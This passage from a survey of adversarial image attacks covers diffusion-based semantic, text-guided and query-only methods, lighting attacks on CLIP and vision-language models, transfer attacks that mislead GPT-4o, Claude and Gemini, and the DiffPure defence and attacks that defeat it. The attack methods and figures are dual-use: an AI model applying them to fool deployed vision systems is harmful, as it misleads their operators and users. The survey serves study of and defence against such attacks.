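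Dai and colleagues took SRNet, a network designed to find messages hidden in images, and trained it further on images from all the attacks they compared. This detector nearly eliminated SemDiff's lead. On images made to fool ViT, AdvDiffuser evaded the detector more often than SemDiff did (58.4% compared with 54.7%). It is hard to tell how useful the detector would be in practice without knowing how often it flags harmless images.

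The adversarially trained model is an Inception-ResNet from 2018, far older than the leaders on RobustBench. Images prepared for ResNet-50 and for ViT had different success rates against it, which suggests that the study transferred them from undefended classifiers instead of attacking the defended model directly. The AdvDiffuser results of Xinquan Chen and colleagues suggest that an attack with access to the defended model's gradients could do much better. The 64.9% for SemDiff is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a strong modern defence, with or without access to its gradients.

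### How much the attributes contribute

Dai and colleagues also trained the attribute networks without the adversarial term, so that the networks learned only what CLIP associates with each phrase. This lowered the success rate on faces from 100% to 76.6%. They repeated the comparison with single attributes, increasing the weight until the classifier made a mistake.

| Attributes | Success with adversarial term | Success without it | Average weight with it | Average weight without it |
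|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 100% | 76.6% | 0.174 | 0.414 |
| Strong jawline | 99.2% | 45.6% | 0.503 | 1.270 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 99.9% | 69.3% | 0.729 | 1.442 |
| Smiling | 100% | 90.6% | 0.433 | 1.293 |

The plain attributes account for some of SemDiff's success. Changing the smile alone fooled its classifier on 90.6% of faces, whereas blending the attribute vectors in SemanticAdv almost never produced an impersonation. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, though, since SemDiff only has to push a face across the boundary between two classes.

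The smile also points to a weakness in the classifier. Dai and colleagues suspect that men in the dataset smile less than women, so the classifier treats a serious face as evidence of a man. Few people would change their answer because of a smile alone. Changing only the smile also worked better than changing all five plain attributes together, even though smiling is one of the five. This is probably because the joint search penalises large weights and the single-attribute search does not, so 76.6% is not the most that plain attributes can achieve.

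But the adversarial term also adds something that the attributes' names don't describe. Without it, success rates ranged from 45.6% for the jawline to 90.6% for smiling, while with it every attribute worked on at least 99% of faces. If "strong jawline" meant the same visible change in both versions, it is hard to see why the adversarial version should work more than twice as often, and at less than half the weight.

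The adversarial version may make a larger or more masculine change at the same weight, in which case the two sets of weights are not comparable. Or it may add a pattern that CLIP's direction loss does not penalise. The attacker tunes few numbers when choosing the weights, but each attribute network can alter the whole of h and has many chances to learn such a pattern during training. Showing people pairs of pictures and asking which attribute had changed would help to separate these explanations, but SemDiff's study has no such test.

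The realism scores are also inconclusive. With all five attributes, the adversarial version had a better FID than the plain one (27.60 versus 36.81) but a worse BRISQUE score (26.59 versus 24.03). Part of its FID advantage may come from needing smaller edits.

### Whether the original label still applies

People also use some of SemDiff's attributes to tell the classes apart. If a dog's fur, ears and snout are changed enough to look like a cat's, the image becomes a picture of a cat. The weights in the example are small, so people would probably still see a dog, but Dai and colleagues did not test this with human viewers.

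Mistakes in gender classification are harder to establish because the faces are synthetic. With no real person whose sex could determine the correct label, the label depends on viewers' impressions, which a stronger jaw and heavier eyebrows may change. Making a woman smile less is a more convincing way to show a classifier's mistake.

The guard classifier offers only limited protection. VGG16 is an image network trained on the same kind of data as the victim, so it may share the victim's errors. Its term in the objective is also only a penalty, which the attack can outweigh. When Dai and colleagues increased the weight of this term, the attack needed larger attribute weights and FID got worse, as expected if the two classifiers relied on some of the same cues.

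Changing the church attributes is less likely to change the correct label, since a church at night is still a church. Blur preserves the label in principle, but enough of it would make the object hard for people to recognise too.

### Generating an image from a written description

An attacker can also start from a sentence. In most such methods, the text specifies what the picture must still show, and optimisation determines what else changes.

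*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat". Stable Diffusion represents each word as a list of numbers called a token embedding. The attack keeps the starting noise fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust only the embedding of "cat" until a classifier stops labelling the picture as a cat. The resulting pictures differ from the starting ones in colour, background, viewing angle and style, but the attacker does not select any of these changes.

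SD-NAE fooled a ResNet-50 in 43.5% of 200 attempts, each with up to 20 optimisation steps. Changing the starting noise instead worked in 10% of attempts, and changing the embedding of the whole prompt worked in 20%. Lin and colleagues suggest that changes to the whole prompt are partly wasted on words unrelated to the object. They counted an attempt as successful if the picture at any step fooled the classifier while still showing the right object. They judged what the pictures showed themselves, using ten classes chosen to be easy to recognise.

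**NatADiff** puts the wrong class into the description as well. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) note that classifiers' ordinary mistakes often involve features associated with the wrong class, as when a network labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough. They argue that guidance like AdvDiff's misses such features and in effect adds a small pixel perturbation.

NatADiff therefore combines two prompts, one naming the true class y and one naming both y and the wrong class ỹ:

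ε̂ = ε̂(no text) + (1 − μ) · ω · v(y) + μ · ρ · v(ỹ and y)

Each v is the change its prompt makes to the noise estimate, ω and ρ set the guidance strength, and μ sets the influence of the joint prompt. The attack also adds a gradient from the surrogate classifier, computed from its average response to several transformed copies of the picture. Averaging favours visible features over fine noise, which rarely survives a crop or rotation.

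The next table gives error rates for pictures made to fool a ResNet-50. "AdvDiff guidance" is Collins and colleagues' version of AdvDiff, run on Stable Diffusion. The wrong label was either random or the class with the most similar name according to CLIP. The defence averages predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each picture.

| Attack and wrong label | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with the defence | Average of eight other networks |
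|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff guidance, random | 99.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| AdvDiff guidance, similar | 99.9% | 65.8% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9% | 85.7% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar | 99.3% | 96.6% | 64.3% |

NatADiff transfers better, but these figures probably overstate the effect of both attacks. The networks misclassified only 5.7% of clean pictures, but those were real photographs. Classifiers may make more mistakes on Stable Diffusion's pictures even without an attack. When Lin and colleagues generated ordinary pictures for 100 random ImageNet classes, their ResNet-50 reached 90% accuracy on only 25 of the classes.

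For AdvDiff with random labels, the defence lowers the error rate on ResNet-50 to about the level on the other networks. This suggests that roughly 30% of the generated pictures would fool a classifier without any attack. If so, NatADiff itself adds about 20 percentage points to the transfer rate with random labels and about 35 with similar ones.

Naming both classes in the prompt accounts for only part of NatADiff's success. With random wrong labels, the average success rate over all nine networks was 52.1% without the joint prompt and 56.8% with it at the chosen setting of μ = 0.2. Keeping the joint prompt but removing the transformed copies lowered the rate to 48.7%. Raising μ to 0.5 increased it to 69.5%, but some pictures then showed both objects, and others showed only the wrong one.

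Collins and colleagues checked the labels by showing 22 participants 60 pictures each, drawn from 148 easily recognised classes, and asking whether they saw the true class, the wrong class or neither. Participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. This is better evidence than SemDiff offers, but the test left out harder classes, such as similar dog breeds, which also count towards the success rates.

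### A stricter way to count success

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the problems of similar classes and of pictures that were hard to begin with. They define a semantic-constrained adversarial example as one that fits a written description but makes a model give a conflicting answer. They use WordNet, a database of word meanings, to group ImageNet's labels into broader classes. An attack succeeds only if the model's answer falls outside the correct broader class, so calling a great white shark a "tiger shark" no longer counts.

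The generator must also produce an unattacked twin of each picture. The success rate is

(pairs in which the twin is classified correctly and the attack succeeds) / (pairs in which the twin is classified correctly)

Pictures that would have fooled the classifier without the attack therefore do not count. Excluding them doesn't prove that the attacked picture keeps its label, so Hu and colleagues also measure how similar it is to its unattacked twin.

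Their own attack, **InSUR**, steers the picture while it is still mostly noise. It previews the finished picture using up to four coarse denoising steps, rather than estimating it in one step, and computes the classifier's gradient from the preview. With a ViT surrogate and the broader labels, the preview raised average success from 43.3% to 60.1%. InSUR also limits how far the attacked picture may drift from its twin, and it can apply the text mainly to the middle of the picture, which leaves the background freer to vary.

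The table shows average success on six networks, including the ResNet-50 surrogate. MI-FGSM is the momentum-based pixel attack from the face experiments.

| Attack | ImageNet labels | Broader labels | LPIPS with ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% | 0.201 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.457 |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.031 |

The stricter labels lower each attack's success rate by 14 to 19 percentage points, so confusion between similar classes explains much of the attacks' apparent success. InSUR has a low LPIPS, which shows that its pictures stay close to their twins. Some of its changes are easy to name, such as fog around a castle or different lighting on a jellyfish, but the method doesn't require this, because the description constrains the picture's content without specifying the change.

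InSUR had some success against models that answer questions about images. Using CLIP as the surrogate, Hu and colleagues made pictures of four kinds of vehicle and asked two models to choose the kind shown in each picture. The attack succeeded in 22.2% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 pictures, and the models are small and dated by current standards.

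They also generated three-dimensional objects and rendered them from different angles. ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the objects before the attack and 2.8% after it. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of the objects ResNet-50 had initially recognised.

### Using adversarial images as CAPTCHAs

A website can use the same techniques to keep out bots. A CAPTCHA is a test, often of identifying objects in pictures, that people should pass and programs should fail. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, generate the pictures from class names, which avoids collecting and licensing photographs. A language model first expands the name into a sentence, such as "A goldfish swims in the bowl". A diffusion model then draws the scene, while CLIP keeps the image close to the sentence and gradients from three known classifiers push it towards a wrong label.

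On classifiers that supplied no gradients, the method succeeded in 95.4% to 99.4% of cases. However, the published algorithm checks the target classifier's prediction at every step and stops once the prediction is wrong. A website cannot do this with a bot whose model it doesn't know, so the success rate would probably be lower in that use. The classifiers are also old, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to EfficientNet (2019). Du and colleagues did not test a model that can answer questions about images, which a bot's operator could easily use instead.

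A CAPTCHA can look strange and still be useful, as long as people can name the object. Du and colleagues write that people cannot distinguish their pictures from normal ones, but they report no human tests of that claim or of whether users could solve the puzzles.

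## Attacks that can only query the model

Most of the diffusion attacks described so far compute gradients, either from the victim or from a surrogate. People who attack a deployed system can often only submit images and see the outputs. The 2018 hue-shift attack worked within this limit by trying random colours until the label changed. Two attacks from 2026 use diffusion models under the same limit. AdvDiffEdit, from *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026), relies only on whether the label has changed. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Yuhang Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also uses the victim's probabilities.

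### Redrawing a picture until the label changes

AdvDiffEdit builds on SDEdit, an editing method that adds noise to a photograph's latent code and lets a diffusion model remove it again. A number t, the strength, sets how far towards pure noise the code goes. At low strength the model restores nearly the same picture, and at high strength it redraws much of it. The attack runs as follows:

1. It adds random noise at strength 0.3, computes a one-step preview of the finished picture and submits the preview to the classifier. It tries up to 50 noise samples.
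2. If no preview changes the label, it raises the strength, to 0.6 at most, and tries again.
3. Once a preview changes the label, it nudges the noise in random directions. It keeps any nudge that brings the preview closer to the original without restoring the correct label.
4. It denoises the code fully and submits the result. If the label is wrong, the attack is over. If denoising has brought back the correct label, it lowers the strength and starts again from the new picture.

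The preview in step 1 saves a full denoising run for every query, but a wrong label on the preview may not survive to the finished picture. Wang and Cullina give an informal argument for lowering the strength between passes. Let m measure how far a picture lies beyond the classifier's boundary, on the wrong side, and let Δ(t) be the largest difference in m between a preview and its finished picture. Then

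m(finished) ≥ m(preview) − Δ(t)

Strong noise makes it easier to cross the boundary, but weaker noise leaves less denoising to do, so Δ(t) should be smaller and the wrong label should be more likely to last. The paper assumes that Δ(t) shrinks and does not measure it. The argument also needs m to be negative on the correct side of the boundary, but the paper defines m as a distance, which can't be negative.

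In practice, the attack relies mostly on raising the strength. With the longer version of step 3, which uses about 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 5.4% of images when the strength was capped at 0.3. Success rose to 30.7% with a cap of 0.4, 72.4% with 0.5 and 93.7% with 0.6. DiffAttack goes only a quarter of the way back towards noise.

A diffusion model that starts from the halfway point can redraw the markings that distinguish one dog breed from another. The search then selects a redrawn image that the classifier labels differently, and for closely related classes the new label might be right. Wang and Cullina set the cap at 0.6 to limit changes of meaning, but they did not ask people to label the results.

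### Success, realism and defences

With its default settings, AdvDiffEdit used about 1,000 queries per image on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table compares it with HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a pixel attack that also uses only the model's output labels, and with two diffusion attacks that use gradients. All four attacks generated their images to fool a ResNet-50. The transfer column shows the average result across three other networks.

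| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Transfer | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, 5,000 queries | 92.0% | 7.1% | 115.0 | 0.043 |
| AdvDiffEdit | 96.8% | 59.5% | 68.2 | 0.144 |
| ACA | 88.8% | 55.4% | 63.4 | 0.137 |
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 61.7% | 62.2 | 0.127 |

HSJA's images fool other networks little more often than unaltered pictures do, and networks like these get roughly a tenth of the unaltered pictures wrong. AdvDiffEdit's images transfer about as well as those from gradient attacks, although it has no access to gradients. This is good evidence that redrawing a picture changes features that many classifiers share.

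AdvDiffEdit's pictures look far more like photographs than HSJA's as measured by FID, but by LPIPS, the other realism score, they are over three times as far from their originals as HSJA's are. Pixel attacks get closer to the original the longer they run. At 1,000 queries the average L2 distance was 71.4 for HSJA and 62.1 for AdvDiffEdit, but by 20,000 queries HSJA's had fallen to 10.9. AdvDiffEdit stops at its first success, so it can't use extra queries to get closer.

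LPIPS figures are especially hard to compare across papers. ACA scores 0.137 here, 0.386 in tests by Yuhang Chen and colleagues, and about 0.6 to 0.7 in the papers on SCA and HAM. Differences that large must come partly from how each team ran the attack or computed the score.

To test defences, Wang and Cullina prepared the images on an undefended ViT-B and transferred them to the defended models. DiffPure redraws each image with a diffusion model before classification. The last row averages the results for four adversarially trained networks.

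| Defence | AdvDiffEdit | DiffAttack | ACA | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 46.3% | 38.5% | 52.0% | 2.0% |
| R&P | 51.5% | 35.9% | 57.3% | 6.6% |
| DiffPure | 67.5% | 54.2% | 64.7% | 17.7% |
| Adversarial training | 56.5% | 52.2% | 57.9% | 8.9% |

HSJA's column roughly shows how often each defended system errs when the attack contributes almost nothing. DiffPure seems to cause many errors by itself, so the 67.5% overstates what AdvDiffEdit achieved against it. But the table may also understate the attack, because an attacker with query access could submit images directly to the defended system and keep searching until it misclassified one. These experiments did not try that.

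### Using the victim's probabilities

A bare label says nothing about whether a failed attempt came close. Probabilities do, and Yuhang Chen and colleagues use them to estimate the gradient that they cannot compute. Let S(x) be the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the most likely wrong class. The attack adds small random changes uₖ to the latent code x, submits each resulting picture, and averages the changes according to how much they raised S:

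ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [ S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x) ] / η · uₖ

Here q is the number of random changes and η is their size. The attack then moves each value of the code by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of ĝ, as PGD does with pixels.

As in DiffAttack, the attack inverts the photograph through only the last five denoising steps. It alters the code there and again after each step, because each denoising step tends to pull the picture back towards the original class. With 120 queries in each of the six rounds, the attack uses at most 720 per image. No value may change by more than 0.1 within a round, but the changes can accumulate across rounds. Using all the queries on the starting code instead took 4.7 to 9.8 times as long and fooled the victim classifiers less often.

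The study used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and eleven victim models: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. For the transfer attacks, the table gives averages over the surrogate models. It shows the stronger version of APA. The query attack uses ZOsignSGD, which applies the formula above and was the best of the six search methods tried.

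| Attack | Queries per image | Average accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0 | 58.4% | 67.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Query attack | up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Query attack | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |

The query attack beats APA by 5.6 percentage points on average and has a much better FID. Its advantage is largest on the two MLP-Mixers, but on Swin-B, APA leaves slightly less accuracy (21.2% compared with 22.4%). The comparison is also uneven, because a transfer attacker prepares a picture once, without contacting the victim, and can use it against any number of systems, whereas the query attacker must start again for each victim. Attacking with 1,000 pictures can take 720,000 queries, which would be expensive on a paid service.

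The search method matters as much as the number of queries. SimBA, which changes one value of the code at a time, still left the classifier with 70.8% accuracy after 720 queries. Changing a single value has too little effect on the picture for a search of this length to make much progress.

Yuhang Chen and colleagues also adapted HSJA, which sees only the predicted label, to the latent code. Against ResNet-50 it left 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for the attack that reads probabilities. After 7,200 queries it did worse, leaving 45.2%, because HSJA moves its pictures ever closer to the classifier's boundary and many slipped back across it when the researchers saved them as ordinary 8-bit images. AdvDiffEdit has the same access and did much better on a ResNet-50, but its images were less realistic. Its FID was 6.0 points above DiffAttack's in the same paper, while that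 of the 720-query attack was 5.8 points below.

### What the FID of 59.6 leaves out

The original photographs score 57.8 rather than 0 in this comparison, because FID measures them against a separate reference set. An FID of 59.6 is therefore almost as good as the score without any attack. The lowest score among the six search methods was 57.6, slightly better than the originals. An attack is unlikely to make photographs more realistic, so differences this small are not evidence of a difference in realism.

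FID can also fail to detect a change of label. If an attack turned every lorry into a convincing bus and vice versa, the score might barely change.

The study's supplement compares each picture with its original. The 720-query attack has an LPIPS of 0.107, compared with 0.143 for DiffAttack and 0.220 for APA. Its PSNR of 23.3 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 17 steps out of 255. Most of this change probably comes from inverting and compressing the photograph, since SimBA's pictures differed from the originals by about 15 steps even though they usually failed to fool a classifier.

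None of these scores involves a human viewer. Yuhang Chen and colleagues describe the visible changes as mostly fine texture, for example on a licence plate or the ground. If that is typical, the original labels probably still fit the pictures, but the attack is semantic only in the loose sense that DiffAttack is.

### Pulling the picture towards the wrong class

A diffusion model that has learned what every class looks like can also help to choose the direction of the attack. After each step, Yuhang Chen and colleagues look up the wrong class that the victim currently finds most likely and add it to the text guidance:

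ε̂ = ε̂(no text) + w · [ ε̂(true class) − ε̂(no text) ] + s · [ ε̂(wrong class) − ε̂(no text) ]

This takes one extra query per step. The weight w is 2.5, and s is either 1.5 or 2.5. When s is 2.5, the prompt for the wrong class has the same weight as the prompt for the right one.

| Guidance towards the wrong class, 720-query attack | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
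| s = 1.5 | 7.9% | 63.0 | 0.132 |
| s = 2.5 | 6.1% | 67.4 | 0.164 |

This kind of guidance adds features of the wrong class to the image, and if it adds enough of them, the classifier's new answer is correct. This is a more serious problem than the loss of realism. Some of NatADiff's images had the same problem and showed only the wrong object.

A toy example in the supplement illustrates the danger, though the researchers present it as a success. They drew points from three overlapping clouds, trained a small network to tell the clouds apart, and attacked it. The plain query attack fooled the network in 10% of runs and the guided version in 100%. But a network trained on such points should place its boundaries close to where one cloud gives way to the next, so a point that crosses a boundary is then usually more typical of the other cloud.

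The guidance is much weaker on photographs than this suggests. With guidance at s = 1.5 and no direct changes to the latent code, ResNet-50 still had 85.2% accuracy, so few pictures can have turned into the other class, at least at that setting. The guidance seems to move pictures towards the decision boundary, and the query attack then pushes them across it.

A milder alternative leaves the wrong class out of the prompt. It searches for a small change to the numbers that represent the original prompt, and keeps the direction that raises the victim model's probability for a wrong class. This reduced the model's accuracy to 15.4%, with an FID of 60.1. But it used up to 665 queries, and the plain attack did better with 720, so for this search method the extra queries are more effective when used on the latent code.

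### Defended models from 2018

Yuhang Chen and colleagues also attacked four adversarially trained networks of the Inception family, this time querying them directly. Average accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6% with 720 queries, and to 5.5% with the stronger guidance. Accuracy was 16.5% under APA, 35.4% under ACA and 43.9% under DiffAttack.

AdvDiffEdit was tested on the same four networks. Wang and Cullina trace them to a 2018 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who trained networks on noise from single-step attacks, much of it prepared on other models, to make them resist transferred noise. Today's leading defences build instead on Mądry and colleagues' training with PGD, and RobustBench tests them with attacks that can read the model's weights, which the 2018 networks were not designed to resist.

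The older adversarial training seems to help little against the query attack, which left an ordinary Inception-v3 with 5.3% accuracy and the three adversarially trained versions with 7.0% to 10.1%. Modern robust models might do better, because their predictions change less when the attacker changes the image slightly. They might also fail, since AdvDiffuser left the leading robust models of 2023 with almost no accuracy when it could use their gradients. Tests on the Inception networks can't settle this question.

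### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input, and many people now use them in place of classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Few studies since 2025 have measured semantic attacks on these models. Those studies mainly cover CLIP and older open models such as LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, and the commercial models they test date from 2024 and early 2025.

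Lighting changes are the best-studied case. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) placed three imaginary lamps in a photograph and had a diffusion model relight the scene. An evolutionary search adjusted the lamps' position, brightness and spread, using only CLIP's scores for 80 category names. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Yingying Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best position, shape and colour for one half-transparent triangle of light, which someone could project with a torch and a coloured sheet. Both teams used the same 300 photographs. The table shows CLIP's accuracy.

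| CLIP model | Original | Random lamps | Searched lamps | Searched triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Random relighting causes between 36% and 62% of the drop in accuracy that the searched lamps cause, depending on the model. Some of the drop may come from the relighting model, which redraws the photograph and can degrade it. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the originals at 3.65 on a four-point scale and that of the attacked pictures at only 2.11 to 2.17. The triangle does far more harm although it covers at most about 5% of a square picture, but a bright triangle is more like a sticker than a change in the weather. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*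 (Chengyin Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does search over weather, varying raindrops and the accompanying light, and also reports substantial errors.

The relit pictures also lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions, though the effect was weaker. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on the originals, 50% under random lamps and 43% under lamps chosen to fool CLIP. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the answers.

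The closest evidence for commercial models comes from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which introduces a pixel attack and compares it with AdvDiffVLM, an unrestricted attack that uses a diffusion model. Both attacks use open models to prepare a picture that is meant to make the commercial model describe a chosen scene instead of the real one. Each cell gives the share of 100 pictures that misled the model at all, then the share that produced the chosen description.

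| Model | AdvDiffVLM | Pixel attack, 8/255 | Pixel attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61%, 12% | 61%, 20% | 97%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 46%, 8% | 37%, 8% | 89%, 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 41%, 9% | 25%, 3% | 67%, 26% |

AdvDiffVLM had no general advantage over pixel attacks, even though it has no pixel limit and its images were less similar to the originals. On Claude 3.5, it did better than the pixel attack limited to 8/255, but on all three models it did far worse than the one limited to 16/255.

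Newer commercial models appear only in tests of pixel perturbations. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average targeted success of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Such figures depend on how closely the model's answer has to match the target. The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded in 3.3% to 15.0% of cases on slightly older models from the same three companies, using a strict similarity threshold of 0.9. These results show that altered images can fool the models, but because the perturbations imitate another picture, they provide little evidence of how the models handle fog or a new coat of paint.

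### Commercial vision services

The recent tests on image-labelling services also use pixel changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) needed only 10 to 20 queries per picture on services such as Google Cloud Vision and Tencent's, using only the returned labels. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 images against Baidu's service. The hundreds of queries that Yuhang Chen and colleagues assume could therefore be feasible for a paying customer. It is unclear whether their attack would work on these services, because a labelling service returns scores for its own open-ended list of tags rather than probabilities for 1,000 known classes.

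Laboratory results may not show how well an attack works on a deployed face recognition service, which finds the face, rotates it into a standard position and crops it before comparing it with others. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 published methods for altering photographs so that face recognition fails, including some that add make-up or use diffusion models. None of the post-2021 methods whose evaluation code they could read was tested with the rotation step. When they put the same altered photographs through a realistic pipeline, the dodging success rate of MI-FGSM, a pixel attack, fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The rate for their own attack, which relies on coarser patterns, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

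The loss comes mainly from resampling, which disturbs a fine pattern tuned to one pixel grid. Including the rotation and crop in the optimisation recovered most of the loss and raised attack success by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and three recognition models that the attacks had not used. SemanticAdv's older results on Face++ are not affected because the service processed those photographs itself.

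## Cleaning an image with a diffusion model before classifying it

Defenders can also use diffusion models, to remove an attacker's changes before classifying the image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Alotaibi and Ahmed call it the canonical defence of this kind. DiffPure works with an existing classifier and assumes nothing about the form of the attack, so in principle it could defend against semantic changes as well as pixel noise.

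### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image, as in a diffusion model's training, up to a chosen step t*, where 0 is the original image and 1 is pure noise. The noisy image is the sum of the original weighted by √α and noise weighted by √(1 − α), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. A standard diffusion model then removes the noise, with some fresh randomness at every step, and the classifier receives the result. Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 against pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a typical size of 43/255, more than five times the attacker's limit.

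A single photograph x and its attacked copy x + δ show why noise helps. After the first stage, each could have become any of a cloud of noisy images. The two clouds have the same spread, and their centres are √α · δ apart. The KL divergence between them is

α · ‖δ‖² / 2(1 − α)

which shrinks towards zero as α falls. Nie and colleagues prove the general version: the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images never grows as noise increases. Their theorem holds for any change, including a new coat of paint, but it doesn't say how much noise is enough. By the formula above, a change with ten times the L2 length needs a hundred times the ratio (1 − α)/α to reach the same divergence, and by then little of the picture may be left.

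A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the original. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/α − 1) + C₂ · ½ ln(1/α)

where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the amount of noise. The last two terms grow with the noise and ‖δ‖ stays fixed, so the bound is lowest when there is no purification at all. It describes the damage that purification can do but not the benefit, and the best step has to come from experiments.

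On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised it on attacked images from 77.43% to 81.40%. With still more noise, accuracy on attacked images falls too, because the model starts to redraw the object. The best t* also depends on the attack: it was 0.075 for L-infinity noise but 0.15 for StAdv, which bends the picture slightly by shifting pixels. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a major weakness because one setting can't suit every attack.

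### The original results and later attacks

A fair test of DiffPure requires gradients through the whole denoising process, which would normally take too much memory to compute. Nie and colleagues obtained them by solving a second differential equation and averaged them over 20 random runs. Under AutoAttack, a WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 kept 40.93%, compared with 37.89%. These were strong results in 2022, but the leading adversarially trained models have since exceeded both accuracies.

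In one of the paper's comparisons, a deterministic version of the denoising process, which aims at the same distribution of natural images, did slightly better on clean images but kept only 39.86% accuracy under attack. This suggests that much of the protection came from randomness, not just from moving images back towards natural ones. An attacker can partly cancel the effect of randomness by averaging over more runs.

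DiffPure appears much more robust when the attacker ignores it. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then purified the images, which left 87.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *DiffAttack* (2023), which shares only its name with the latent-code attack, explains that earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers had failed because gradients vanished or exploded through the denoising steps, memory ran out, and randomness hindered the attacks. It introduced an attack designed to overcome all three problems.

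*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) compared such attacks on 500 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 4/255. The paper's own attack, PGDTransfer, runs ordinary PGD through a fast stand-in purifier that denoises in three steps. It averages five random runs for each gradient and never uses DiffPure itself. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 mislabelled the attacked pictures after DiffPure had cleaned them.

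| Attack | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 6.0% |
| BPDA, which treats the purifier as changing nothing when it computes gradients | 15.8% |
| The 2023 DiffAttack, run through the stand-in | 60.0% |
| PGDTransfer | 63.6% |

Plain PGD causes almost no errors beyond those DiffPure already makes, but an attacker with a rough copy of the purifier defeats it on most pictures. PGDTransfer took 2.3 minutes per picture. Keeping a purifier's details secret therefore offers little protection, even against pixel noise, which purifiers are best suited to remove.

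### The argument from the set of natural images

The usual explanation of purification is that natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and adversarial noise pushes a photograph out of it. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats adversarial images as outliers and purification as their return to the natural set. Its experiments found that even blurring moves attacked images in roughly the right direction. Zhang and colleagues compared the features of several sets of images. Pictures from a good generator were about as close to clean photographs as other clean photographs were, while attacked images were much further away.

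Both studies used pixel-bounded attacks. A semantic attack can produce an image that still looks natural, since a red car repainted blue is an ordinary picture of a blue car. In a latent-code attack, a diffusion model generates the altered picture, and Zhang and colleagues found that images from this kind of model are close to clean data. The attacker may choose codes that normal sampling would rarely produce, so the pictures can still be unusual, but a purifier is much less likely to change them than images with added pixel noise.

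The size of the noise supports this argument. At t* = 0.15, the ImageNet setting, the noise typically changes each colour value by about 66 steps out of 255. Averaged over the 50,176 red values of a 224×224 picture, it comes to only 0.3 steps, so the uniform red shift of 25.5 steps from the earlier example remains obvious. A fine chequerboard of the same strength is just as detectable, but the denoiser has learned to remove such patterns because, unlike slightly redder colours, they are rare in photographs.

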